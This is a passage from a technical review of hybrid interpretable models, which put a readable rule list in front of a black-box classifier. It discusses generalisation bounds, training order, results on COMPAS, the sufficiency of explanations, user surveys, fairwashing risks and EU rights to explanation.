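They also point out that the bound is trivial at T = 0 and T = 1. At T = 0 it equals 1 + K_h·e^(−εN), which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The extra 1 appears because the rules have not been tested on any example. But at T = 0 the rules make no predictions, so their quality doesn't matter and the ordinary bound K_h·e^(−εN) applies to the black box alone.

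A more serious weakness is that an intermediate T appears better because it is compared with two ends where the theorem gives a needlessly poor bound. In the coloured squares, with inputs spread evenly over the board, T is 16/36. The theorem then requires 515 examples for the guarantee that simple counting gives with 197. That is more than the 280 needed for the complex model alone. Part of the reason is that the theorem counts all 2³⁶ black boxes, although they can differ in only 2²⁰ ways outside Ω. If it counted only those 2²⁰, it would still require 311 examples.

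The same holds in general. For a known region there are at most K_h·K_r wrapped models, so the ordinary bound is

$$P = K_h K_r e^{-\varepsilon N},$$

which doesn't depend on T. For any m, the two terms in the proof multiply to exactly P, and two positive numbers whose product is P add up to at least 2√P. B is an average of such sums and of the one-sided cases, which count as at least 1. Whenever B is below 1, it is therefore at least 2√P, which is larger than P. Since P is at least K_h·e^(−εN), B is also larger than the ordinary bound for the black box alone, provided that a perfect black box exists.

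The theorem therefore cannot show that a wrapped model generalises better than its black box. It also doesn't show that the wrapped model generalises worse, because a high upper limit on the risk of failure doesn't mean the risk is high. The counting argument for the squares is better evidence that regularisation is possible. Ferry and colleagues were more cautious in the abstract of the 2024 journal version than in 2023, writing that the best transparency "suggests" that simpler answers can act as regularisation.

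### A bound for a black box that is already trained

Wrapping starts from one finished black box, h, so the learner no longer chooses among K_h models. Taking some inputs away from h cannot undo its overfitting on the inputs it still handles. Setting K_h = 1 does not make the theorem apply either, because a perfect wrapped model would then need rules that corrected every mistake h makes.

Even with h fixed, a rule layer can replace its overfitted predictions inside Ω. If h has fitted noise in the training data there, a rule that pools many examples may be less affected by that noise. Any benefit from regularisation therefore comes from correcting h's predictions.

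A simpler bound applies here and doesn't require a perfect model. If one wrapped model is chosen before anyone looks at n held-out examples, its measured error rate on them is the average of n independent zeros and ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this rate differs from the true error rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

In practice, the learner picks a rule list after seeing the examples and may pick one that was merely lucky on them. The union bound allows for this by adding up the probabilities for all L possible lists. The chance that any of them is off by more than ε is then at most 2L·e^(−2nε²). If the user accepts a total risk of δ, solving for ε gives the margin

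$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2L/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Frost and colleagues count at most |R|^k lists of k rules from a pool of |R| candidates. For lists of four rules from a pool of 300, that is 300⁴, or 8.1 billion. This number includes shorter lists, since repeating a rule doesn't change a list's predictions. With δ = 0.05, the margins are as follows.

| Fresh examples | One list chosen in advance | Any of the 8.1 billion lists |
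|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.0 percentage points | 8.1 percentage points |
| 20,000 | 1.0 percentage points | 2.6 percentage points |

If the chosen wrapped model is wrong on 12% of 2,000 fresh examples, its true error rate is between 3.9% and 20.1% with at least 95% confidence. With 20,000 examples, the range narrows to between 9.4% and 14.6%. Even when the search covers billions of lists, the margin of error grows slowly with the number of lists, L, because it depends on L only through its logarithm. Letting every candidate rule predict either label would multiply the number of lists by 16, but would raise the margins only from 8.1 and 2.6 points to 8.6 and 2.7.

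The bound holds for random local search, exact search and greedy search because it covers every list they could return. It also applies to transparency, which is an average of zeros and ones recording whether a rule handles each input. Frost and colleagues use the argument for transparency and for the share of mistakes among the inputs that rules handle. Their printed version of Hoeffding's inequality omits the factor of 2 for deviations in both directions, but this hardly changes the results. Their bound on the share of mistakes requires many more examples. For the same 300 rules and lists of four, it requires about 960,000 to guarantee a margin of five points when T is at least 0.5.

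The examples must be fresh, meaning h was not trained on them. In the main papers, the rules were learned on h's training examples, so neither column of the table applies to the error rates measured there.

### A small gap is not an improvement

The bound limits the gap between measured and true error, but it doesn't guarantee that the wrapped model will be more accurate than h. If h is wrong on 10% of new inputs and the best list raises this to 12%, the bound still holds.

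Showing an improvement requires comparing two measured error rates. The black box alone is a wrapped model with an empty rule list, so both rates can be off by the amounts in the last column. This bound cannot rule out luck for a measured gain of less than about 16 points with 2,000 examples, or about five points with 20,000. Most of the reported gains over a good black box are a point or two.

A separate test set is much more useful for this purpose. The user tests only the list that the search has already chosen, so there is no need to allow for the billions it rejected. The user can also count corrections and new errors on the same test cases, which usually gives a more precise comparison than two separate error rates.

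### Training the rules first

Ferry and colleagues also reverse the usual order, in what they call the Pre-Black-Box approach. Their method, HybridCORELS-Pre, learns the rule list first and then trains a black box for the inputs that the list leaves over. The user again sets a minimum transparency, and the search looks for the list with the lowest value of

$$\frac{\text{errors of } r \text{ inside } \Omega + \text{unavoidable errors outside } \Omega}{N} + \lambda\,|r|.$$

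The unavoidable errors are again those from examples with identical features but different labels. The search runs before the black box exists, so it counts all of the future black box's other predictions as correct. Adding a rule can therefore never reduce the error count. The search adds rules only to reach the minimum transparency, and with no minimum it would return an empty list. In the experiments, transparency on the training data was indeed very close to the minimum.

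The black box then trains on all the examples, with each one outside Ω weighted e^α times as much as one inside, where α is a number the user chooses. All examples count equally when α = 0. A mistake outside Ω counts about 2.7 times as much as one inside when α = 1, and about 7.4 times as much when α = 2.

Keeping the examples inside Ω in the training set guards against overfitting when few examples lie outside it. Suppose T = 0.95 and there are 1,000 training examples, so 50 lie outside Ω. Those 50 have 5% of the total weight at α = 0, 12.5% at α = 1 and 28% at α = 2. At α = 10, the largest value Ferry and colleagues tried, they have 99.9%, so the black box in effect learns from 50 examples.

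Moderate weighting usually helped. With AdaBoost as the black box, α = 2 improved test accuracy outside Ω in 93% of the experiments. The largest improvement at any α was 2.27 points, on the employment data with a minimum transparency of 0.95. The black box handled about 5% of the inputs there, so the whole wrapped model's accuracy rose by only about 0.11 points. On the Adult Income data, very strong weighting at the same transparency led to overfitting. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji's software package, *HybridCORELS*, leaves the weighting off unless the user sets α.

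With this order, the certificate of optimality covers only the rules, not the accuracy of the wrapped model. The user also has to train a new black box, so a hospital that bought a finished risk score can't use the method on it.

### The gain on COMPAS

The clearest sign of better generalisation came from HybridCORELS-Pre. On COMPAS, Ferry and colleagues consistently found a middle range of transparency where its hybrid models were more accurate on test data than the black box alone. Their example puts three rules about age and prior crimes in front of a random forest. The rules answered 42.7% of the test cases, and the model as a whole was right on 68.1%.

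The size of the gain is harder to establish because Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) plot the random forest's own accuracy without giving the number. The chart's accuracy axis is labelled from 66% to 68%, so the gain is probably no more than two or three points. As a rough comparison, the best black box that Frost and colleagues found for their own version of COMPAS was 66.8% accurate. If the random forest had the same accuracy, the gain would be 1.3 points, or about 16 of the 1,230 people in the test set.

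A difference of 16 people on one test set could easily be luck. The pattern is more convincing because it appeared in averages over five random splits, although those splits reuse the same 6,150 records. It also appeared with the variant of HybridCORELS-Pre that chooses rules only for their own accuracy. Ferry and colleagues see the result as support for their theory, but they leave explaining it to future work.

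Regularisation may explain the gain. Most people's outcomes in these data are hard to predict, so a random forest can fit a lot of noise, while three broad rules can fit little of it. The extra weight on the remaining examples may also have made the new forest better at its narrower task. The usual order may not have produced the same gain because of the shortage of training errors described earlier.

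A simple way to distinguish between the first two explanations would be to put the same three rules in front of the original random forest without retraining it. If the gain remained, the rules would be responsible, and someone with an already trained black box could get it too. If the gain disappeared, the retraining probably caused it.

Later work has not settled the matter. In 2026, Jabbar Zare and colleagues trained wrapped models on COMPAS in both orders, again with random forests, but they didn't report the forest's accuracy on its own. In some settings, test accuracy improved when they limited how unevenly the rules covered different demographic groups, which they interpreted as a slight regularisation effect. This result compares wrapped models with each other, so it doesn't show an advantage over the black box.

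Elsewhere the evidence for better generalisation is weak. On the two census datasets, the rule layers that Ferry and colleagues tested matched the black box but did not clearly beat it. Above a transparency of about 0.85 on the employment data, HybridCORELS-Pre did worse than the methods that learn their rules after the black box is trained. Across the 13 datasets of Frost and colleagues, the wrapped model beat the black box on only one, by 0.2 points, although their method is designed for transparency rather than maximum accuracy.

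### Training both parts at once

In either order, one part is fixed before training of the other begins. Joint training would let the rules and the black box adapt to each other, and could in principle find the best wrapped model overall. The theorem also describes this case most directly, since its learner chooses h, r and Ω together.

Ferry and colleagues called this an open challenge in 2023. The learner would have to express the rules and the black box in a single optimisation problem, which would tie the method to particular kinds of black box. Training the two parts separately, in either order, works with almost any black box. In their July 2026 survey, Vidal and Ferry still describe the HybridCORELS methods as a choice between these two orders.

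Someone who can retrain the black box could approximate joint training by learning rules around h, retraining h with more weight on the inputs the rules don't cover, and repeating these two steps. If they keep the old part whenever the new one doesn't improve the objective, performance on the training data never gets worse. But the process can stop at a pair that neither step can improve alone, even though changing both parts together would give a better model. Each round also refits the same examples, so the final comparison with the original black box needs a test set that no round has used.

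## What explanation people receive

A rule layer gives a reason to each person whose case a rule decides, whether or not the layer improves accuracy. The 52-year-old patient can learn that the model predicted no heart disease because the patient is over 40 and has a chest pain type other than "asymptomatic". These conditions are the actual reason for the prediction, because the black box h was not used.

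The rule only describes a pattern in the records of 303 patients. It doesn't explain why older people with chest pain would be free of heart disease. It also doesn't show what h would have predicted, although the hospital could run h as well and tell patients if the two predictions differed.

A reason can also help people plan. Frost and colleagues compare two explanations for a refused loan. An applicant can act on "your credit utilization is above 20%", but not on "your credit utilization is exactly 34.12%". Reducing utilization to 15% would not guarantee approval, though, because that rule would no longer apply but a later rule or h may still lead to a refusal.

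### Sufficient explanations

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) is the source of the requirement that everyone who meets an explanation's stated condition receive the same prediction. The paper calls this sufficiency and distinguishes it from a weaker property, consistency. Suppose a program labels a photograph "savannah" and explains this with "contains a zebra". The explanation is consistent if all photographs that receive it get the same label. It is sufficient if all photographs that contain a zebra get the same label, including those that receive another explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree".

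Dasgupta and colleagues measure both properties on a scale from 0 to 1. For an input x with a given explanation, the sufficiency is

$$\Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \;\big|\; \text{the explanation of } x \text{ also holds for } x'\big),$$

where x′ is a random input from the population and f is the whole model.

The heart-disease model shows how consistency and sufficiency differ. Suppose 100 patients meet the conditions of the chest-pain rule, but 20 of them also match the cholesterol rule, which the model checks first. The other 80 all get the explanation "over 40, with chest pain" and the prediction "no heart disease", so the explanation is perfectly consistent. Its sufficiency is only 0.8, because the 20, including the 58-year-old, meet the same conditions but are predicted to have heart disease. If the 52-year-old and the 58-year-old compared explanations, the 52-year-old could fairly ask why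 the same facts led to opposite predictions.

Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve. If a black box uses only a patient's record and always gives the same answer to the same input, the complete record is a sufficient explanation. But the complete record is useless as a reason, so Frost and colleagues ask for explanations that are simple as well as sufficient.

### The mammogram list

Frost and colleagues illustrate their method with three rules for classifying a mass on a mammogram. The first predicts "benign" if the mass is round and has a circumscribed (sharply outlined) margin. The second predicts "benign" if the mass is oval and its margin is not ill-defined. The three rules classify 63% of the test cases, and a neural network classifies the rest. Together, the rules and network are 79% accurate, within one percentage point of the network alone.

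In a rule list, the full explanation consists of the matching rule and the failure of every rule before it. For an oval, circumscribed mass, the full explanation would be "not both round and circumscribed, but oval with a margin that is not ill-defined". An oval mass cannot be round, so the second rule is sufficient by itself. An explanation from the third rule must also include the failure of the first two, unless the third rule also predicts "benign" or its conditions exclude the first two rules.

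The same reasoning shortens explanations in any rule list. An explanation needs to include an earlier rule only if that rule predicts a different label from the rule that applied and the same person could match both. If the labels are the same, a person who matched the earlier rule would get the same answer anyway.

In the employment list from HybridCORELS-Post, the fourth rule predicts "employed" for a reference person with no disability. That condition is not a sufficient explanation, because the third rule predicts "not employed" if the same person is native-born and in the highest age group. The explanation must therefore include the first and third rules, but it can omit the second because that rule also predicts "employed". The full explanation simplifies to a reference person with no disability who is either below the highest age group or a man born abroad. This shows that the prediction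 can depend on sex and birthplace, which are not in the fourth rule.

### Why a negative rule needs an exception

Hybrid Rule Sets (HyRS) check the positive rules first, so a matching positive rule is always a sufficient explanation. A matching negative rule is sufficient only if the explanation also states that no positive rule applied.

For one person, this statement can be short, because a single failed condition excludes a rule. The chest-pain rule's age condition excludes the heart-rate rule, and the 52-year-old's cholesterol of 210 excludes the cholesterol rule. Three conditions are therefore enough to explain the result: over 40, chest pain of a type other than "asymptomatic", and cholesterol below 234. The normal thal result could replace the cholesterol level, so this patient has at least two correct explanations of equal length.

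Long lists are harder to shorten. Frost and colleagues' list for FICO credit data has 28 rules with up to two conditions each. The explanation for an applicant who matches only the last rule might need 29 conditions, the two that matched and one failed condition from each of the other 27 rules, even though this applicant counts as fully explained under T.

A decision tree has no hidden exceptions, because each input follows a single path that lists every question asked. In the bird experiment in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, the path is a sufficient explanation with up to eight conditions, but only in terms of the concepts given to the tree. Two photographs of the same bird can still get different answers if the image network detects different concepts in them.

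### Which methods meet the standard

Frost and colleagues compare eight methods, including their own, and judge that only theirs and Wang and Lin's give sufficient explanations. Their main objection to the others is that a separate gate could send two people who match the same rule to different models. They reject decision sets, which Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, because the rules are unordered and a tie-breaking function chooses the label when several match. Matching one rule therefore does not determine the label.

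These verdicts are hard to reconcile with how the methods work. HybridCORELS produces the same kind of rule list as Frost and colleagues' own algorithm, and its rules alone determine which cases go to h. HyRS has the same structure as Wang and Lin's rule sets, which pass. With two categories, Rafique and colleagues' linear competitors are equivalent to Wang and Lin's linear model, which also passes. If an explanation may include everything that decided the case, as Frost and colleagues allow for their own lists, most of the verdicts change.

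| Method | Published verdict | Sufficient if the explanation includes everything that decided the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Frost and colleagues' rule lists | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and Lin's hybrid models | Yes | Yes |
| Hybrid Rule Sets | No | Yes |
| HybridCORELS | No | Yes |
| Linear competitors | No | Yes, with the scores and margins |
| Companion Rule Lists | No | Yes, if h always takes over at the same point in the list |
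| Decision sets | No | Yes, if a fixed rule breaks ties |
| Mixture of experts (Ismail and colleagues, 2022) | No | Only if people can read the gate |

The objection does apply to Companion Rule Lists when users choose between the rule and h case by case, because two people with identical records can then get different answers. It also applies to Ferry and colleagues' general definition, which allows any claimed region, and to the neural selectors in Ghosh and colleagues' concept-based method.

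### Rules for one outcome only

Explanations become much simpler if all the rules predict the same label. For example, a lender that has to justify only refusals could use only refusal rules. No rule can then override another, so each matching rule is enough to determine the prediction, without exceptions. An applicant who matches two rules can receive both reasons, such as that their income is too low and their credit utilization too high. Frost and colleagues' algorithm and its guarantee still apply without changes.

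T is a poor measure of such a layer, and the share of unfavourable decisions that come with a reason is more useful. If the rules refuse 200 of 1,000 applicants and h refuses another 100 of the remaining 800, T is only 0.2, but two-thirds of the refused applicants get a reason.

The simplicity also has a drawback for applicants. A refusal rule changes the outcome only for people h would have approved. If h would have approved 30 of the 200, those 30 lose a loan, and no applicant gains one. The lender should check how many of the 30 would have repaid before calling the layer an improvement for its customers.

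People can also read the rules of Anchors, a post-hoc explainer that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, as having no exceptions. Each rule has a precision, which here means the share of matching inputs that get the same prediction. Dasgupta and colleagues show that this is the same as the sufficiency defined above. At a precision of 95%, one in 20 people who meet the stated condition gets a different answer. Frost and colleagues describe an applicant who is refused a loan because of a salary of 15,000, then finds that someone earning 10,000 got one. A rule layer prevents this by also refusing the person earning 10,000, which may be a new error.

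### How much accuracy people would give up

Pan and colleagues surveyed 154 people about whether they would accept lower accuracy in return for an explanation. They discarded ten responses that failed validation questions. Each participant saw 12 of 18 questions, based on Companion Rule Lists for income, credit and reoffending. Each question described a person and offered a choice between a rule and a black box, with the estimated accuracy of both.

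In one question, the participant played a judge deciding a sentence. The rule predicted that people with more than one probation officer and no recorded time from violation to hearing would not reoffend, and it was 66.2% accurate. The black box was 69.3% accurate, and its explanation was listed as "Unknown". Choosing the rule meant a relative accuracy loss of (69.3 − 66.2)/69.3, or about 4.5%.

About 80% of the participants accepted the rule at a relative accuracy loss of up to 4%. At a loss of 5%, roughly another 20% switched to the black box. At least 30% still preferred the rule at a loss of 25%. Pan and colleagues conclude that people are strict about accuracy but differ so much that users rather than designers should choose between the rule and the black box.

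The percentages are imprecise. If every question was shown equally often, about 96 people answered each one, so a result of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, although several questions may have had similar losses.

The participants' average age was 28. Most were computer science or business students, and the rest were researchers in fields such as medicine and pharmacy. People aged 30 or under chose rules more often than older participants, so a sample closer to the general population might have been less willing to give up accuracy. The judge's question also asked participants to choose as someone using a prediction, and a defendant might choose differently. Participants' answers had no real consequences.

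Relative loss is also hard to interpret because its effect on the error rate depends on the starting accuracy. A 4% relative loss raises the error rate from 30% to 32.8% for a model that starts at 70% accuracy, but from 5% to 8.8% for one that starts at 95%, which is a much larger proportional increase in the number of people harmed. The survey used difficult prediction problems, so its 4% figure should not be applied to a highly accurate medical test.

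### Who goes without an explanation

Frost and colleagues describe the rules as dividing the population into an easier part, where people can get both an accurate prediction and an explanation, and a harder part, where getting an accurate prediction means going without an explanation. People with unusual or borderline records are more likely to be in the harder part. They also have more cause to question their predictions, since h tends to make more errors there.

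Even when T is high, every unfavourable prediction can go unexplained. Wang's model for young people exposed to violence has a single rule, which covers 78% of them (T = 0.78) and predicts no delinquency. Every prediction of delinquency therefore comes from h and has no explanation.

Some demographic groups may also receive explanations less often. If the rules cover 640 of 800 people in one group and 60 of 200 in another, T is 0.7 overall but 0.8 in the larger group and 0.3 in the smaller. The learning procedure can contribute to such gaps. Pan and colleagues considered only rules that match at least 5% of the examples, so a group that makes up 4% of the data could never have a rule of its own. Its members get an explanation only if they fit a rule that also covers enough people outside the group.

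The limit that Jabbar Zare and colleagues place on differences in coverage equalises how often groups get reasons, but not how accurate the rules are for them. A group could gain explanations while losing accuracy, so anyone using the limit should also compare corrections and new errors by group.

### Certifying the rules and reviewing the rest

Ferry and colleagues note that with higher transparency, people can understand and possibly certify more of the predictions. A cardiologist could review each heart-disease rule once, before the hospital uses it, and an approval would cover every patient the rule matches. Staff could spend their remaining time on the cases that go to the black box h.

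Pan and colleagues' juvenile data suggest how much this could help. If only the first rule is used, h handles about 160 of every 1,000 young people and makes about 50 errors on them. A random 160 would contain only about 17 errors. Reviewers who checked only h's cases would therefore see three times as many errors for the same amount of work, but they would miss the roughly 56 errors that the rule makes.

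Finding a case to review is easier than judging it, because h gives reviewers no reason for its prediction and the outcomes may be hard for anyone to predict. If reviewers simply accept h's prediction, the review achieves nothing. A trial could measure whether review helps by comparing reviewers' final decisions with the true labels, but none of the main experiments on rule layers included reviewers.

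### Fairwashing

A readable rule layer could also make an opaque system look more trustworthy than it is. Ferry and colleagues cite research on "fairwashing", which means making an unfair model appear fair. That research concerns explanations of black boxes, where someone who can choose among many approximate explanations can pick one that hides the model's use of race or sex. Aïvodji and Hara, who co-wrote the 2019 paper *Fairwashing*, both later worked on rule layers.

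This trick does not work inside Ω, because the published rule makes the decision there. But an organisation could publish harmless rules for the easy cases and let h discriminate in the rest. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of two groups. For each group, the rules handle 400 applicants and approve 300. h then approves 60 of the remaining 100 in one group and 20 of the remaining 100 in the other.

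| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the rules | 300 of 400 | 300 of 400 |
| Approved by h | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Approved overall | 72% | 64% |

The lender could truthfully advertise T = 0.8 and rules that approve both groups equally often. An auditor who read only the rules would find no problem, because the whole difference between the groups comes from h. The auditor needs outcomes by group for the cases outside Ω to detect that difference. A published T should therefore come with separate error rates and outcomes for the rules and for h.

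### Legal rights to an explanation

European Union law gives some people a right to an explanation, whichever part of a wrapped model decided their case. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Automated credit assessment*, a press release of 27 February 2025 from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the court's ruling in case C-203/22 on what that phrase means. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

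The court's ruling concerns automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. The company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not concise or intelligible enough. Telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result could be appropriate. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

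A short sufficient explanation fits these requirements well because it names the data that mattered and the procedure that used them. Sending the customer the whole list of 28 rules might still not meet them. To say what would have changed the result, the company also has to rerun the complete wrapped model with different data, since a case that no longer matches one rule may just go to h.

When h makes a decision, the rule layer shows only that no rule applied. The company still owes the customer an explanation, even if T is 0.9 and rules decide nine-tenths of all cases. It could rerun h with changed data and report which changes reverse the result. That would be a partial explanation, but it is less clear whether it would describe the "principles actually applied".

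Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. These include systems used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human helps to make.

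Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, left the article unchanged but postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, including the provision that classifies them as high-risk, to 2 December 2027. So it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

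The amended Act generally covers a high-risk system already in use before the rules start only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Adding a rule layer to an old credit model after December 2027 might count as a significant design change, which would bring h's decisions under the Act as well.

The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that people must always have a right to a meaningful explanation that lets them challenge a decision. Frost and colleagues accept that their approach may be unsuitable where regulators require explanations for everyone. A lender under such a requirement would have to explain h's decisions another way, or replace h with a readable model and accept any loss of accuracy.
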